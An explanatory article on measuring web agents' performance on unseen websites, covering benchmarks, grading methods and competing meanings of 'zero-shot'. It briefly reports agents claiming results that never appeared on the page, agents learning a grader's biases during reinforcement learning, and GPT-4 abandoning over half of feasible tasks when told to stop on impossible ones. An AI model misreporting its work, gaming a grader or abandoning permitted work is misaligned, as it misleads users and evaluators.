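# Zero-Shot Performance of Web Agents on Unseen Websites: Definition and Measurement

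## What is a web agent, and how is it scored?

A web agent is a language model, together with the program around it, that carries out tasks on websites through browser actions such as clicking, typing and scrolling. A person gives it an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent works through the site's pages until it finishes or runs out of steps. Researchers measure web agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on chosen websites, and report the success rate, which is the share of tasks that a grader judges completed. They often call the result zero-shot, which loosely means that the agent had no examples or earlier practice. Whether that is true depends on the model's earlier exposure to the website, which can happen at several points.

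### One task, step by step

Suppose a user wants the cheapest refundable room for two in Lisbon on the night of 12 March, and the agent starts on the home page of a booking site. The program around the model, called its harness, opens the page in an automated browser and converts it into an observation, which the model can take as input. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is a test environment that can supply the page as raw HTML, an accessibility tree or a screenshot. Raw HTML is the page's source code, a long tree of nested elements. The accessibility tree keeps only the elements relevant to what the page displays, each with its role (such as link or button), text and properties.

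*MolmoWeb* (Gupta, Wolters and colleagues, 2026) uses screenshots for its agents because an accessibility tree can take up tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) for one page, and the code beneath a page varies between sites and shifts with minor updates. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of an agent on tasks from Booking. The version with screenshots completed 43.2% of them, and the version with only the accessibility tree completed 2.3%. The paper attributes the gap to calendars and similar components, which turn into long and tangled text. On the recipe site Allrecipes, which is mostly text, the text-only version did slightly better.

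The model replies with a short line of reasoning and one action. Harnesses differ in how the model indicates which element it means. In WebArena every element has a number, so if the observation lists a button as `[1582] Add to Cart`, the action `click [1582]` presses it. He and colleagues draw numbered boxes on the screenshot. MolmoWeb, the agent that Gupta and colleagues trained, gets no such labels and outputs the coordinates of the point to click.

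The browser carries out the action, the page changes, and the harness passes the new page back to the model. He et al. write this loop as follows. At step t, the model M receives the context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ, I), which contains the earlier observations o and actions a, the current observation, and the instruction I. It returns an action aₜ = M(cₜ), and the next observation is oₜ₊₁ = E(oₜ, aₜ), where E is the browser and the website together. In practice the harness trims the context. He et al. keep only the three latest observations, along with every earlier thought and action.

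To find the Lisbon room, the agent might type the city, open the calendar, choose the dates, press search, tick free cancellation, sort by price, open the top result and check the cancellation terms. Its last action ends the attempt and returns the name of a hotel and a price. The recorded sequence of pages and actions is called a trajectory. If the agent gets stuck and keeps reopening the calendar, the harness stops it at a step limit, which varies between tests. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) allowed its three agents 20, 25 and 30 steps.

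### Where the test website runs

Somebody then has to check the answer, and how they can do so depends on who controls the website.

Zhou and colleagues released WebArena as an environment that researchers can host themselves, with a benchmark of 812 tasks written from 241 templates. The agent works on running copies of a shop, a discussion forum, the code-hosting service GitLab and a shop's content management system, and it can also use a map and a copy of the English Wikipedia. Later papers such as *SkillWeaver* (2025) usually count five sites, including the map and leaving out Wikipedia. A script resets everything to the same starting state, so two agents tested a year apart start from identical pages. WebArena offers limited variety because a full working copy of a modern website is hard to build.

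Other benchmarks send the agent to real websites. The WebVoyager benchmark, which shares its name with He and colleagues' agent, has 643 tasks on 15 live sites, including Amazon, Booking and GitHub. Online-Mind2Web, which Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *An Illusion of Progress?*, has 300 tasks on 136 live sites. *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) lists 139 sites for it, but the original paper and the dataset card both give 136. Live sites are realistic, but they change. On a single day in November 2025, Online-Mind2Web's maintainers replaced 36 tasks that no longer worked or had run into CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to block automated visitors.

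A replayed website is a recording of a real one. For *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) had people demonstrate 2,350 tasks on 137 websites, and researchers have since tested agents on the stored pages. Xue and colleagues point out that an agent can only follow the demonstrator's route, because the recording contains nothing else. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) describe the same limitation in the Wayback Machine, the public archive of old web pages, where an agent gets an error if it leaves the archived path.

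*Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann et al., 2026) gets closer to a working site by recording all the traffic between browser and server and playing the responses back. Requests contain timestamps and session tokens that differ on every visit, so simple playback can't match new requests to the recorded ones. The pipeline therefore replays each session, finds the parameters that changed, and writes rules for ignoring them. It keeps a recording only if an agent can finish the task on it with the network cut off. The team used the resulting 15,600 environments for training rather than testing.

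### Who decides that the task is done

A program can grade tasks on a self-hosted site. When a WebArena task asks for an answer in words, the program checks whether the agent's answer matches a stored one exactly or contains certain phrases. When the task is to change something, the program inspects the website itself. For example, if the task is to post a question about whether one needs a car in New York, the program fetches the newest post and checks that its address is in the right forum and that its text contains the required words. The steps the agent took don't affect the score. Zhou and colleagues use a language model only for answers whose wording can vary, such as "2h58min" and "2 hour 58 minutes". These checks depend on the stored answers being right, so *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses WebArena-Verified, a re-release with audited tasks and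 reference answers.

A program often can't check an agent's answer on a live booking site against a stored one, because the cheapest room may be different tomorrow. He et al. could attach a definite answer to only 22.3% of the WebVoyager tasks, so they used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, as the judge. It received the task, the agent's answer and the screenshots, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. On 300 tasks, its verdicts matched human ones 85.3% of the time when it saw the whole trajectory and 75.3% when it saw only the last screenshot.

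Xue and colleagues split the judgement for Online-Mind2Web into three steps. A model first lists the key points of the instruction, which here are Lisbon, the date, two guests, refundable and cheapest. It then rates each screenshot's relevance from 1 to 5, and the system keeps those that score 3 or more. Finally, a model reads the key points, the remaining screenshots and the list of actions, and returns success or failure. The judge does not rely on the agent's final answer, because agents sometimes report things that never appeared on the page.

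This judge's prompt requires the agent to use the site's sort function for a word like "cheapest", unless the page already shows every option. An agent looking for the Lisbon room would therefore fail if it read four pages of results, compared the prices and named the right hotel without sorting. A program that matched its answer against a stored one would pass it. Both kinds of grader make mistakes, but they can score the same attempt differently even when each applies its rules correctly.

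The success rate is then the share of tasks completed, with no partial credit, so it falls quickly as tasks get longer. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) tested ten openly available models on tasks built from small interactions such as setting a filter or picking a date. On average, the models completed 62% of tasks with one interaction and close to 0.62ⁿ of tasks with n interactions, which is about 15% for four interactions. The success rate also depends on how many attempts are allowed. Kar and colleagues report that their agent completed 39.2% of Online-Mind2Web with one attempt per task, and 68.8% when a task counted as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded.

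### Where knowledge of a website gets in

Language models are pretrained to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. This text can include a site's own pages, its help articles and forum threads about its quirks. Self-hosting a test site doesn't remove this prior knowledge. WebArena's GitLab runs the real GitLab software, so anything a model has read about GitLab's menus applies to the test site too.

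For many web agents, the next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect trajectories and train the model to reproduce them step by step. Training lowers −log π(y | x), where x is the instruction, the page and the history, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the demonstrated action y. MolmoWeb learned from 278,500 trajectories on about 2,600 web domains. Crowdworkers recorded some of them, and an agent running on Google's Gemini produced many of the others. That agent worked from the accessibility tree, but the software saved a screenshot at every step, so MolmoWeb could learn to take the same actions from screenshots. A trajectory teaches general habits, such as closing the cookie banner before searching, and details of its particular site, such as where to find the price filter.

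In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the actions from successful attempts more probable. Kar and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on 51,700 successful trajectories, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 20,000 tasks, half on recorded websites and half on websites that a coding model had created. Bai and colleagues trained theirs with reinforcement learning on live websites. In both cases the reward came from a grader like the ones above, so an agent can also learn the grader's biases.

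A model's weights are fixed at test time, but the harness can still help it a great deal. Some of this help is general. Pham-Dinh and colleagues had one copy of a small model plan while another carried out each step, and its success rate on a set of WebVoyager tasks rose from 45.5% to 59.9% with no extra training. When Zhou and colleagues told their agents to stop if a task looked impossible, GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. Removing that instruction raised its overall success rate from 11.70% to 14.41%. Other help is specific to the test sites. In one comparison in *SkillWeaver*, the agent gets ready-made programming interfaces to the WebArena sites, which the researchers took from documentation, partly in the sites' own source code, so it can act without having to find the right button on a page.

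Two results on Online-Mind2Web show why this matters when reading a score. The larger MolmoWeb model, with 8 billion parameters, completed 35.3% of the tasks. MiniWebAgent, the planning agent of Pham-Dinh and colleagues, uses a model half that size and completed 33.9% of a 280-task subset, with a standard error of 2.8 points, so the scores are about level. But MolmoWeb's training tasks covered popular websites and "benchmark evaluation sites", while MiniWebAgent trained on 52 synthetic websites and saw no benchmark trajectories in that training. The comparison is loose because the task sets, harnesses and model sizes differ. Even if these matched, the two scores would not be equally good guides to performance on an unfamiliar site, such as a small hotel's booking page. MiniWebAgent's score was measured in much the same situation, but an unknown part of MolmoWeb's may come from training on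 the test sites.

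## What does "zero-shot" mean for a web agent?

Papers on web agents mix two senses of "zero-shot", often without defining the term. In one common sense, an agent is zero-shot if its prompt contains only the instruction, the page and the usual list of actions. MolmoWeb and MiniWebAgent are both zero-shot in this sense when prompted that way. In an older sense, which comes from a different field, an agent is zero-shot only on websites it did not see during training. MolmoWeb is therefore not zero-shot in the older sense on the benchmark sites its developers trained it on.

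### Classes missing from the training data

The older usage comes from classification, where a system assigns an image or other input to one of several classes. *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks* (Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio, 2008) proposed that a system could attempt a problem from a specification, with very few examples or none, and tested this on character recognition and a ranking problem from drug discovery. According to an explainer by Facebook, researchers now call this zero-shot learning. The newer name appeared a year later in the title of *Zero-shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes* (Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues, 2009).

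Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, developed the idea for photographs. They describe each animal by attributes such as colour and shape, train detectors for those attributes on pictures of other animals, and then recognise a new animal from its description. For instance, a system could learn spots from Dalmatians and a cat's build from lions, then recognise leopards without training on any leopard photographs. The training classes Y_tr and test classes Y_ts must have no member in common (Y_tr ∩ Y_ts = ∅). The system still learns from thousands of pictures of other animals and is given a description of a leopard.

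In *Zero-Shot Learning*, Xian, Schiele and Akata (2017) found that standard tests broke this rule. Researchers commonly fed their systems image features from a neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Six of the ten test animals in Lampert and colleagues' dataset, including leopards, were also ImageNet training classes, as were seven of the twelve test classes in a second dataset. Every method scored higher on the overlapping classes than on the others. Xian and colleagues argued that extracting features is part of training, and they drew new splits without the overlap. They also ruled out adjusting a method's settings on the test classes.

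Whether a web agent is zero-shot depends on all of its training, including the base model's training before it learned to use websites. A developer who watches an agent fail on the test websites and rewrites the harness until it succeeds has tuned on the test set, even if the model's weights never change.

Another objection to the early tests was that they were unrealistic, because every test image came from an unseen class and the system knew this, as *Predicting Visual Exemplars of Unseen Classes for Zero-Shot Learning* (2016) points out. In the "generalized" setting, test images come from both seen and unseen classes and every label is available, so the system can mislabel a leopard as a lion. Xian and colleagues summarise performance with the harmonic mean, H = 2·s·u / (s + u), where s and u are the accuracies on seen and unseen classes. With s = 80% and u = 20%, the ordinary average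 is 50% but H is 32%, so H better reflects the low accuracy on unseen classes.

People use web agents on both familiar and unfamiliar sites, so testing on both is closer to real use than testing on either alone. The analogy to classification is loose, because an agent doesn't have to choose among websites the way a classifier chooses among labels. But it might still carry over a habit from a familiar shopping site to a new one where the habit fails.

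### No examples in the prompt

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, used "zero-shot" differently. They tested GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters, with three kinds of prompt. A few-shot prompt contains as many solved examples as fit, typically 10 to 100. A one-shot prompt contains one, and a zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction in ordinary language. For example, a few-shot prompt for translating "cheese" into French first shows other translations, such as "sea otter" to "loutre de mer", while a zero-shot prompt just asks for the translation. The model's weights stay the same in all three cases.

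This definition does not specify what was in the model's training data. Brown and colleagues said explicitly that their terms are neutral on whether the model learns a new task at test time or recognises a pattern from training. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, repeats the definitions with this caveat.

GPT-3 answered 64.3% of TriviaQA's trivia questions correctly in the zero-shot condition with no reference text, so the facts must have come from its training data. Brown and colleagues searched that data for test questions, because it included pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that can contain them. They found that this overlap had little effect on most datasets. Where it might have inflated a score, they left the result out or marked it with an asterisk.

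For web agents, the prompt sense and the exposure sense of "zero-shot" need separate names, since an agent can meet either one without the other. An agent is demonstration-free if its prompt contains no worked example. It is site-unseen if the stated parts of its training, harness and memory contain nothing from the test website.

Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, provide a clear case of the first without the second. They had Google's Gemini 3 Pro attempt 3,000 generated tasks on the six WebArena websites, kept the 2,322 trajectories that a judge model accepted, and fine-tuned a model with 9 billion parameters on them. Fine-tuning raised the model's success rate on 381 other tasks on the same six sites from 31.0% to 41.5%. On one task in the shop's administration panel, the model before fine-tuning tried filters for ten actions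 and returned the wrong order. The fine-tuned model clicked the right order on the dashboard and answered in two actions. The fine-tuned model was given only the goal and the page, with no worked example, so by GPT-3's definition it was zero-shot on sites it had been trained on.

Conversely, an agent is few-shot by GPT-3's definition but still site-unseen if it is given two worked examples from an airline's site before a task on a hotel site that is new to it.

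### How papers on web agents use the words

In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino call a model "zero-shot" if they prompted it without training it. This is the "no weight updates" meaning, which Brown and colleagues had already set aside as ambiguous. It covers only what Ishmam and Marino did to the model, not what its developers did earlier. They built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs from different eras of the web. Their best zero-shot result is 29.2%, from a reasoning version of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen-3.

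That history may matter in this test. The encyclopedia's articles come from Simple English Wikipedia, the news from Wikinews, and the shop's 1.18 million products from Amazon, so a model may well have read the article that answers a question before it opens the rebuilt site. Ishmam and Marino note that current models have probably trained on sites with an interface like their fifth design, which imitates today's web.

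The word "domain" can also cause confusion. In *INFINITEWEB*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it to mean a kind of software. They had language models generate websites and trained an existing agent on 600 tasks on them, which raised its score on Online-Mind2Web from 23.0% to 28.7%. They call this "in-domain" generalisation, although they chose the benchmark to test the agent on websites it had not seen in training. Their "out-of-domain" test uses desktop programs.

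In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) trained agents on copies of real websites and also tested them on Online-Mind2Web. They called the result "cross-domain" generalisation, using "domain" to mean roughly a website. *Weasel* (2026) uses "out-of-domain", a term in its title, to mean transfer to unseen websites.

Lù and Reddy also call a test "in-domain", but they mean a test on WebArena, whose sites their agent trained on. A reader who takes the phrase from one paper to another could mistake a test on sites the agent trained on for a test on new ones. Lù and Reddy describe their other four benchmarks as "fully out-of-distribution". One of these, VisualWebArena, takes its shop and forum from WebArena, so the agent had already trained on two of its websites, although the tasks were new.

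These labels affect how people explain results. Chae and colleagues compared their method with Agent Data Protocol, a collection that merges existing sets of agent trajectories. Training on the collection raised a small LLaMA model's score on Online-Mind2Web from 11.36% to 24.09%, close to the 24.55% from their own method. They attribute the gain to overlap, since the collection includes Mind2Web and related data. But the same collection lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 13.18% to 11.36%, so overlap can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that the collection's mixed formats confused that model, but the scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

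### A definition by exposure

A more useful definition lists the six main ways an agent could have had contact with a test website. For each one, the tester records whether contact is present, absent or unknown.

Three of them work through training: pretraining on text from or about the site, supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on trajectories from the site, and practice on a replica of it. Chae and colleagues deliberately used replicas in a second experiment. They cloned WebArena sites, let the agent practise only inside the clones, and treated the originals as stand-ins for real services. Performance improved over successive rounds. An agent like this has no trajectories from the test website, but it has practised on something built to look and work the same way.

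The other three kinds of exposure come through the harness around the model. Harness hints are site-specific instructions or tools. A general list of allowed actions doesn't count, because every agent needs one. Brown and colleagues concede that a test without examples can be "unfairly hard" when even a person couldn't tell what format the answer should take. Memory means notes from earlier tasks on the same site. If a benchmark has forty tasks on one shop and the agent keeps notes between them, only the first task is free of exposure. Exploration is time the agent spends on the site before the scored task begins. Anything it learns during the scored attempt doesn't count as exposure, because the test is meant to measure how well it copes with the site on the spot.

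An agent is then site-unseen relative to a stated list of channels if the tester can mark every channel "absent". "Unknown" must stay a separate value, because a model's developer often has information that an outside tester lacks, and marking a channel "absent" without that information would be an unsupported claim.

The table applies this to four kinds of agent on a public website. All four are demonstration-free because their prompts contain no worked examples.

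| Channel | Commercial model with undisclosed training data | Open model fine-tuned on other websites | Open model fine-tuned on a replica of the test website | Open model that explores the site first and keeps notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | unknown, probably present | unknown, probably present | unknown, probably present | unknown, probably present |
| Trajectories | unknown | absent from fine-tuning, unknown before it | absent from fine-tuning, unknown before it | unknown |
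| Replica sites | unknown | absent from fine-tuning, unknown before it | present | unknown |
| Harness hints | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| Memory | absent | absent | absent | present |
| Exploration before the task | absent | absent | absent | present |
| Site-unseen with respect to | harness, memory and exploration | fine-tuning, harness, memory and exploration | harness, memory and exploration only | harness hints only |

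Lù and Reddy's agent on WebArena would look like the one in the third column, except that "present" would be in the row for trajectories instead. The second column has "unknown before it" because the table assumes the usual case, an open model whose weights are public but whose original training data are not. For example, the agent that Zhang and colleagues started from could already operate graphical interfaces, and their generated websites can account only for the training they added.

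A claim that a test website was "absent" from training is more useful if other people can check it. Chae and colleagues state that they did not clone or train on websites that overlap with the test benchmarks. They also report 136 candidate sites, of which 39 failed to build, and training on 97. That is every site that built, so any exclusion must have happened before they counted the 136 candidates. A list of the 97 sites alongside the test sites would show whether any overlap.

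### The quantity to estimate

With exposure recorded, one can write down what a zero-shot score for web agents ought to estimate:

θ = 𝔼[ p(w) | w ∼ P, w ∉ X ]

Here w is a website drawn from the population P, which consists of a described set of websites and the probability of picking each one. The exposure set X contains every website that reached the agent through any of the stated channels. p(w) is the chance that the agent completes a task picked at random from those that people might want done on w. 𝔼 denotes the average, so θ is the agent's average chance of success on websites from P that are not in X.

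A benchmark gives an estimate of θ from m websites sampled from P, none of them in X:

θ̂ = (1/m) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

The benchmark has nᵢ tasks on website i, and sᵢⱼ is 1 if the agent completed task j on that site and 0 if it failed. The inner sum, divided by nᵢ, is the success rate on one site. The outer sum averages those rates, so each website counts equally, however many tasks it has.

Xian and colleagues average by class for the same reason, since pooling all the images rewards a system for doing well on the classes with the most images. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks on ten sites. One large shop supplies 55 of them, and the agent completes 44, or 80%. The other nine sites supply five tasks each, and the agent completes one of the five on each site. The pooled success rate is 53%, but the average over websites is 26%, which is the better estimate of how the agent will do on the next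 unfamiliar site.

Naming P matters because the same agent has a different θ for each population, such as the most visited sites or the booking pages of small hotels. The rule for picking sites also matters, because a few giant sites dominate the average if sites are picked in proportion to their visits but hardly count if every site is equally likely.

Excluding X also changes the mix of sites left for testing. If an agent trained on the hundred largest shops, only smaller shops remain, and its score on them doesn't predict how it would have done on a large shop it had never seen.

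Practical problems can also shrink the population of sites that a score describes. Some sites in Online-Mind2Web block automated visitors, so Chae and colleagues dropped the affected tasks and kept 220 of 300. This was reasonable, but their scores describe only sites that don't block agents.

### Can a model have no exposure at all?

On the strictest reading, zero-shot means the agent has had no prior exposure to a website, even through pretraining text. A model trained on a large web crawl would already have been exposed to much of the public web. Testing it would require websites it has not been exposed to, and the candidates are sites that went up after its training ended, private company software, and sites that researchers build for the test and keep offline.

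Websites with no trajectories in an agent's training data can still be familiar in other ways. WorkArena, one of Lù and Reddy's benchmarks, runs on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for internal work. Fine-tuning without any trajectories from ServiceNow raised their model's success rate there from 33.3% to 51.5%. But the model could already complete a third of the tasks before fine-tuning, and ServiceNow publishes its documentation on the web. Generated websites can be familiar too. Zhang and colleagues start each one from a short description and a screenshot, both taken from Common Crawl, so the result looks like a real website. How closely a site can resemble existing ones and still count as new is a separate question.

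If the strict reading of "zero-shot" requires only that the model was trained on no page of the site and nothing written about it, a researcher can meet it by building the site after training ends. No web-trained model can meet a requirement that its training included nothing like the site, and zero-shot learning in image classification never required this. Lampert and colleagues trained their system on images of other animals and gave it a description of the new one.

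By Xian and colleagues' standard, a forum thread explaining Booking's filters resembles the description of the leopard, which they allowed, while Booking's own pages are closer to the leopard photographs in ImageNet, which they ruled out. A web crawl contains both kinds of text, and a tester who sees only the finished model can't tell which kind helped it.

Exposure through pretraining also doesn't bias every estimate. If P is the set of popular public sites, the model will have read about the sites people use it on as well as those researchers test it on, so the score can fairly include that knowledge. The score is misleading when applied to sites the model has never read about, such as a company's internal tools. Training on trajectories from the benchmark's own websites, however, may improve performance on those sites much more than on equally popular sites outside the benchmark, which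 would make the score too high even for P.

For most models, then, the useful claims are narrower. One is that the test websites were absent from a particular stage of training. Researchers can test the same model before and after that stage. Chae and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B, which went from 13.18% to 20.45% on Online-Mind2Web. Both versions had the same pretraining, so the difference comes from the added training. But that training may have made the model better at using what it had already read about the test sites, in which case the gain would probably be smaller on obscure sites.

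For a commercial model with undisclosed training data, a tester can claim that the harness contained no hints about the site, memory of it or results from exploring it earlier. Anyone with the harness can check this claim. It is enough for a fair comparison between two harnesses using the same model, but it doesn't show that the model generalises to new websites.

Either claim fits on one line beside the score. "Fine-tuned on 97 recreated websites, none of them in the test; pretraining exposure unknown; no hints, memory or exploration" is longer than "zero-shot", but readers can see from it which websites the score applies to.

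## When does a website count as new?

To check that an agent has not seen a website in training, a tester needs a rule for deciding when two websites are the same. Most researchers count a site as new if no site with the same name appears in the training data. *Mind2Web* uses this rule and adds a broader one based on subject. Its three test sets are still used, for example in *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* (2026).

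### Mind2Web's three test sets

Deng and colleagues picked sites that were popular in the United States and sorted them into five broad subject areas, or domains: travel, shopping, entertainment, information, and service. They kept the information and service sites out of training and used them for the cross-domain test. They held back ten sites from the other three domains for the cross-website test. They then drew 20% of the remaining tasks at random, regardless of site, for the cross-task test and trained on the rest.

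| Set | Tasks | Websites | What the model met in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,009 | 73 | |
| Cross-task | 252 | 69 | other tasks on the same sites |
| Cross-website | 177 | 10 | other sites in the same domain |
| Cross-domain | 912 | 53 or 54 | nothing from the domain |

For an agent that learned to book flights on one airline's site, finding a receipt on that site is a cross-task test, and booking a flight on another airline's site is a cross-website test. Looking up whether ibuprofen interacts with aspirin is a cross-domain test.

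The original paper lists 73 websites for training and another 73 for the cross-domain set. With the ten cross-website sites, that makes 156, but the dataset has only 137. The released data resolve most of this discrepancy. Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, paired the recorded pages with screenshots and dropped some tasks while cleaning the data. They count 73 training sites, 10 cross-website sites and 53 cross-domain sites, 136 in total. The cleaning removed 218 cross-domain tasks, so the missing site was probably removed with them, which would put the full cross-domain set at 54 sites. The cross-domain figure of 73 looks like a copy of the training figure, and *Dual-View Visual Contextualization for Web Navigation* (2024) repeats it.

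The pattern in the original scores still matters, though the scores themselves are now mainly of historical interest. Deng and colleagues scored each step separately. The model received the task, the page and the correct earlier actions, and had to choose the right element and operation. Their best fine-tuned model, a version of Google's Flan-T5, got 52.0% of steps right on known sites, 38.9% on new sites in known domains and 39.6% in new domains. No model completed more than 7.1% of whole tasks in any of the three sets, because a single wrong step fails the task.

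The model scored 13 points lower on new websites, and its score fell no further when the subject area was also new. Deng and colleagues concluded that the difficulty comes mostly from differences in site design and interaction logic, since tasks in different domains share common operations such as searching and filtering.

That conclusion is plausible, but the test sets differ in more than newness. Zheng and colleagues report that cross-domain tasks average 5.9 actions on pages with 494 elements, while cross-website tasks average 7.2 actions on pages with 612 elements. Simpler pages could hide a real drop in performance on new domains. There are also only ten cross-website sites, so two or three difficult ones could pull the average score down.

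Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that the sets are about equally hard in one respect. They prompted GPT-4V to describe each next action in words, and people then identified the element it meant. This method got 61.9%, 65.0% and 62.1% of steps right on the three sets. Nobody had fine-tuned GPT-4V on Mind2Web's training tasks, so the labels "known" and "new" had no particular meaning for it. The score of a Flan-T5 model that they fine-tuned fell from 53.5% on the first set to 41.1% and 38.9% on the other two.

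### When the test tasks resemble the training tasks

The advantage on known sites may also come from test tasks that nearly copy training tasks. In *AdaptAgent*, a study of agents that learn from one or two demonstrations, Verma, Kaur and colleagues (2024) found many such near-copies in the cross-task test. One training task was "find a cheapest flight from London to New York on 9th May", and a test task was "find cheapest flight from New York to Toronto, Canada on 29 April". A model can get most of the second task right by repeating the steps of the first with different cities and dates, so it can score well without understanding the airline's site.

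They measured the resemblance with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words that two tasks share divided by the number of different words in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B are the sets of distinct words in the two tasks. Each of the flight tasks has 12 distinct words. They share eight (find, cheapest, flight, from, to, new, york, on) and together contain 12 + 12 − 8 = 16 distinct words, so J = 8/16 = 0.5. J ranges from 0 for tasks with no words in common to 1 for tasks with the same set of words.

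To repair the split, Verma and colleagues pooled the training and cross-task tasks and found each task's highest similarity to any other task on the same website. They put the K tasks with the lowest values in the new test set and left the rest for training, choosing K so that both sets kept their original sizes.

A made-up travel site with four tasks shows the procedure:

| Task | Most similar other task | Highest similarity |
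|---|---|---|
| find a cheap flight to Rome | find a cheap flight to Oslo | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| find a cheap flight to Oslo | find a cheap flight to Rome | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| find a hotel in Rome | find a cheap flight to Rome | 3/8 = 0.38 |
| check in online | find a hotel in Rome | 1/7 = 0.14 |

With K = 1, the test set contains only "check in online". With K = 2, it also contains the hotel task. Both flight tasks stay in training, so the agent is not tested on one after training on the other. A random split could easily have put one in training and the other in the test set.

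The repair has limits. Word overlap misses paraphrases such as "find the lowest fare to Rome" and "get me a cheap flight to Rome", which share only two words but need the same clicks. The procedure also selects the most unusual tasks on each site, so the new test set may be harder than everyday requests for reasons unrelated to exposure. Finally, the websites themselves are unchanged and were still part of the model's training data.

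Verma and colleagues also fine-tuned CogAgent, an open model already trained to read screenshots of software, and tested it on all three sets, using the repaired version of the cross-task set. The table compares it with the original Flan-T5 model, before and after fine-tuning. The figures are percentages of correct steps, but those for Flan-T5 before fine-tuning may count only whether the model chose the right element.

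| Model | Known sites | New sites, known domains | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 XL, before | 10.8 | 7.8 | 11.7 |
| Flan-T5 XL, after | 52.0 | 38.9 | 39.6 |
| Gain | 41.2 | 31.1 | 27.9 |
| CogAgent, before | 25.1 | 21.3 | 23.3 |
| CogAgent, after | 54.4 | 47.1 | 55.7 |
| Gain | 29.3 | 25.8 | 32.4 |

For Flan-T5, the gains shrink in the order the design predicts, with most of the loss between known and new sites. CogAgent instead gained most in the new domains. The repair may have removed an advantage that came from near-copies. CogAgent's earlier training on interfaces may also have left it less dependent on the sites in Mind2Web. The two models differ in too many ways to tell these explanations apart. A clean test would train the same model on each version of the split.

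Results on whole tasks depart further from the intended order of difficulty. Verma and colleagues found that GPT-4o, prompted without fine-tuning or demonstrations, completed 14.4% of tasks on the known sites, 15.8% on the new sites and 19.5% in the new domains, although Voxel51's *Dataset Card for “Cross-Domain” Test Split in Multimodal Mind2Web* describes new domains as the most challenging of the three settings. Shorter tasks probably account for much of this reversal. A gap between "seen" and "unseen" test sets therefore needs to be compared with the same model's scores before it trained on the seen sites.

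### Different names, same software

Mind2Web's rule treats websites with different names as different, even though many of them are nearly the same to use. Thousands of small shops run on a few commerce platforms, which supply the cart, the checkout and often the page layout. An agent trained on one of these shops has practised most of what it needs for another. Similarly, an agent trained on one GitLab site has practised most of what it needs for a company's private GitLab server. A tester who wants to keep related sites together can group them by address, owner, platform or page structure, and each criterion identifies different related sites.

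The easiest way to tell websites apart is by address, because a program can compare addresses. *WebLINX* (2024), a dataset in which people direct a web agent through conversation, counts 155 sub-domains. Counting this way makes docs.google.com and maps.google.com separate sites, which is reasonable because they work differently. But it also separates amazon.com from amazon.in, even though an agent trained on the American shop has little left to learn about the Indian one.

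Grouping sites by owner or brand handles the Amazon case. *Where You Are Changes What You Get* (2026), a study of web security in different countries, looks for local versions of global sites by comparing each candidate's favicon, or browser-tab icon, with the global site's. Similar icons suggest a shared brand. This method is easy to run on a whole benchmark, but it doesn't group two shops built on the same platform, since each has its own logo. Grouping by parent company can put too many sites together. Booking.com and Kayak have the same parent company, but their pages differ, so treating them as one site would discard a useful test.

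A site can also stay recognisable after its branding is removed. *WebPageBench* (2026) uses mock versions of widely used platforms without their logos. It gives the pages neutral addresses, such as `bench_hotel_search`, so that a model can't fall back on a memorised route through the original. These sites are new by address and brand, but the tasks are based on common purchases and other everyday actions on each site, so the steps may still be close to those on the original.

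Grouping sites by platform most closely matches what an agent can carry over between them, but it takes more work. The tester has to identify the software from traces in the page's code, and large companies often write their own. Two shops on the same platform can also differ a lot if one has paid for a custom design.

Sites can be compared by page structure without knowing who made their software. A program could list the structural patterns on each site's pages, such as a search box inside a top bar or a price inside a product card, and apply the Jaccard formula to the two lists instead of to words. There is little evidence on how often such a comparison would find matches. *Automatic Detection of Webpages that Share the Same Web Template* (2014) describes a method for finding pages built on a common template and reports that no two domains in its experiments shared one. But the experiments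 are more than a decade old, and they looked for a shared template mainly as a way to analyse a single site. Shops on a common platform can also have different templates but the same checkout.

A coarser approach is to group websites by subject. One of the WebLINX test sets holds out whole subcategories, such as recipes, furniture and spreadsheets, from the 50 in the dataset. The researchers automatically picked the subcategories with the fewest demonstrations, which kept the test set to a reasonable size but also made it a test on rarer kinds of site. A conversation can use several websites, so one demonstration can belong to more than one subcategory, which makes a clean split by subject hard. The paper lists 16 subcategories for this test set but only five under the heading "difference", which suggests that the other 11 also appear elsewhere in the data.

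### Is a redesigned website new?

These rules all compare different websites, but a single website also changes, so an agent that learned last year's version may find a different page at the same address today. This is hard to study on live websites because their products, articles and search results change along with the design. *TimeWarp* keeps the content fixed and changes only the interface.

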